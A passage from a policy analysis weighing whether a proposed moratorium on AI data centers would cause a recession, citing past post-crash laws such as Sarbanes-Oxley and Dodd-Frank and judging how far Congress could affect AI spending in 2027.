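Critics of a moratorium say it would also turn a market fall into a recession. Tangermann reports that when a podcast interviewer raised this, Sanders said he was "more than aware" that AI had a significant effect on the economy. But he also said "reap what you sow," and thought the companies should have considered that effect before putting so much money into a technology whose own leaders said it could be very dangerous.

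Sanders has a point about responsibility. The companies chose to build so fast and borrow so much, and their plans depended on towns and states continuing to approve sites. If industries could avoid regulation by becoming a large enough part of the economy, those that grew most recklessly would be the least likely to be regulated.

But Sanders's answer leaves out the electricians who would lose work and the retirement savers who would lose money, most of whom had no say in what the AI companies built. He also accepted the interviewer's premise too easily, because the direct loss of spending would probably not be enough to cause a recession. A sudden ban could do more damage by lowering share prices and hurting lenders, but a moratorium that exempted projects already under construction would reduce that danger.

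None of this is likely to happen while Trump can veto the bill. The claim that Sanders's moratorium will cause a recession is therefore a weak forecast for 2027, though it may still be a good argument against the policy.

### Whether a downturn would protect the industry

A weaker economy could make lawmakers more careful with AI companies. Gioino describes the Democrats' problem as cutting power bills without holding back a technology that drives growth. That gets harder as other growth disappears. Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek that a national moratorium would be "a blunt and economically costly response", although he agreed with Hawley that AI companies shouldn't pass their costs to households. In 2009, during the last financial crisis, opponents of a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions similarly argued that the country couldn't afford higher energy costs in a recession. The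 Democratic House passed the bill that June, but the Senate, also under Democratic control, never voted on it.

Crashes have also led to some of the strictest business laws in the United States. In July 2002, near the bottom of the dotcom crash and weeks after WorldCom admitted to false accounting, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made executives personally certify their companies' accounts. The act passed 423–3 in the House and 99–0 in the Senate, and a Republican president signed it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put new limits on banks after the 2008 crisis.

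These examples suggest that after a crash, Congress tends to avoid measures that raise costs for everyone and to punish whoever investors think deceived them. If AI stocks keep falling, data center construction would slow anyway, so lawmakers may lose interest in stopping it and turn to hidden debts, circular financing and Nvidia's accounts, which would suit Warren's committee. A proven accounting fraud at a large AI company would probably do more to produce 67 Senate votes than any poll on data centers, but nobody had proven such a fraud by early December.

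If AI companies needed a rescue, lawmakers could attach conditions to any money they approved. Democrats who can't pass limits on those companies over a veto might be able to make the limits a condition of the rescue.

### How much Congress could affect spending in 2027

Analysts who expected little change in 2027 cited Trump's veto, which Revell also mentions. They also noted that builders had already started most of the data centers due to open that year.

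CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) seems to disagree, but the analysts it cites expected a nationwide slowdown because of the new Democratic governors, who can delay permits without approval from Congress or the president. Both groups could be right if the states slow projects planned for 2028 while those already under construction continue.

Congress could still raise AI companies' borrowing costs in 2027 by making lenders nervous. A neocloud might pay more to borrow because of a bill that never becomes law, especially if a hearing reveals something about its customers or debts. Democrats may have the most bargaining power over new laws later in the year, because Trump will need their votes to fund the government for the next full budget year, which begins on 1 October 2027.
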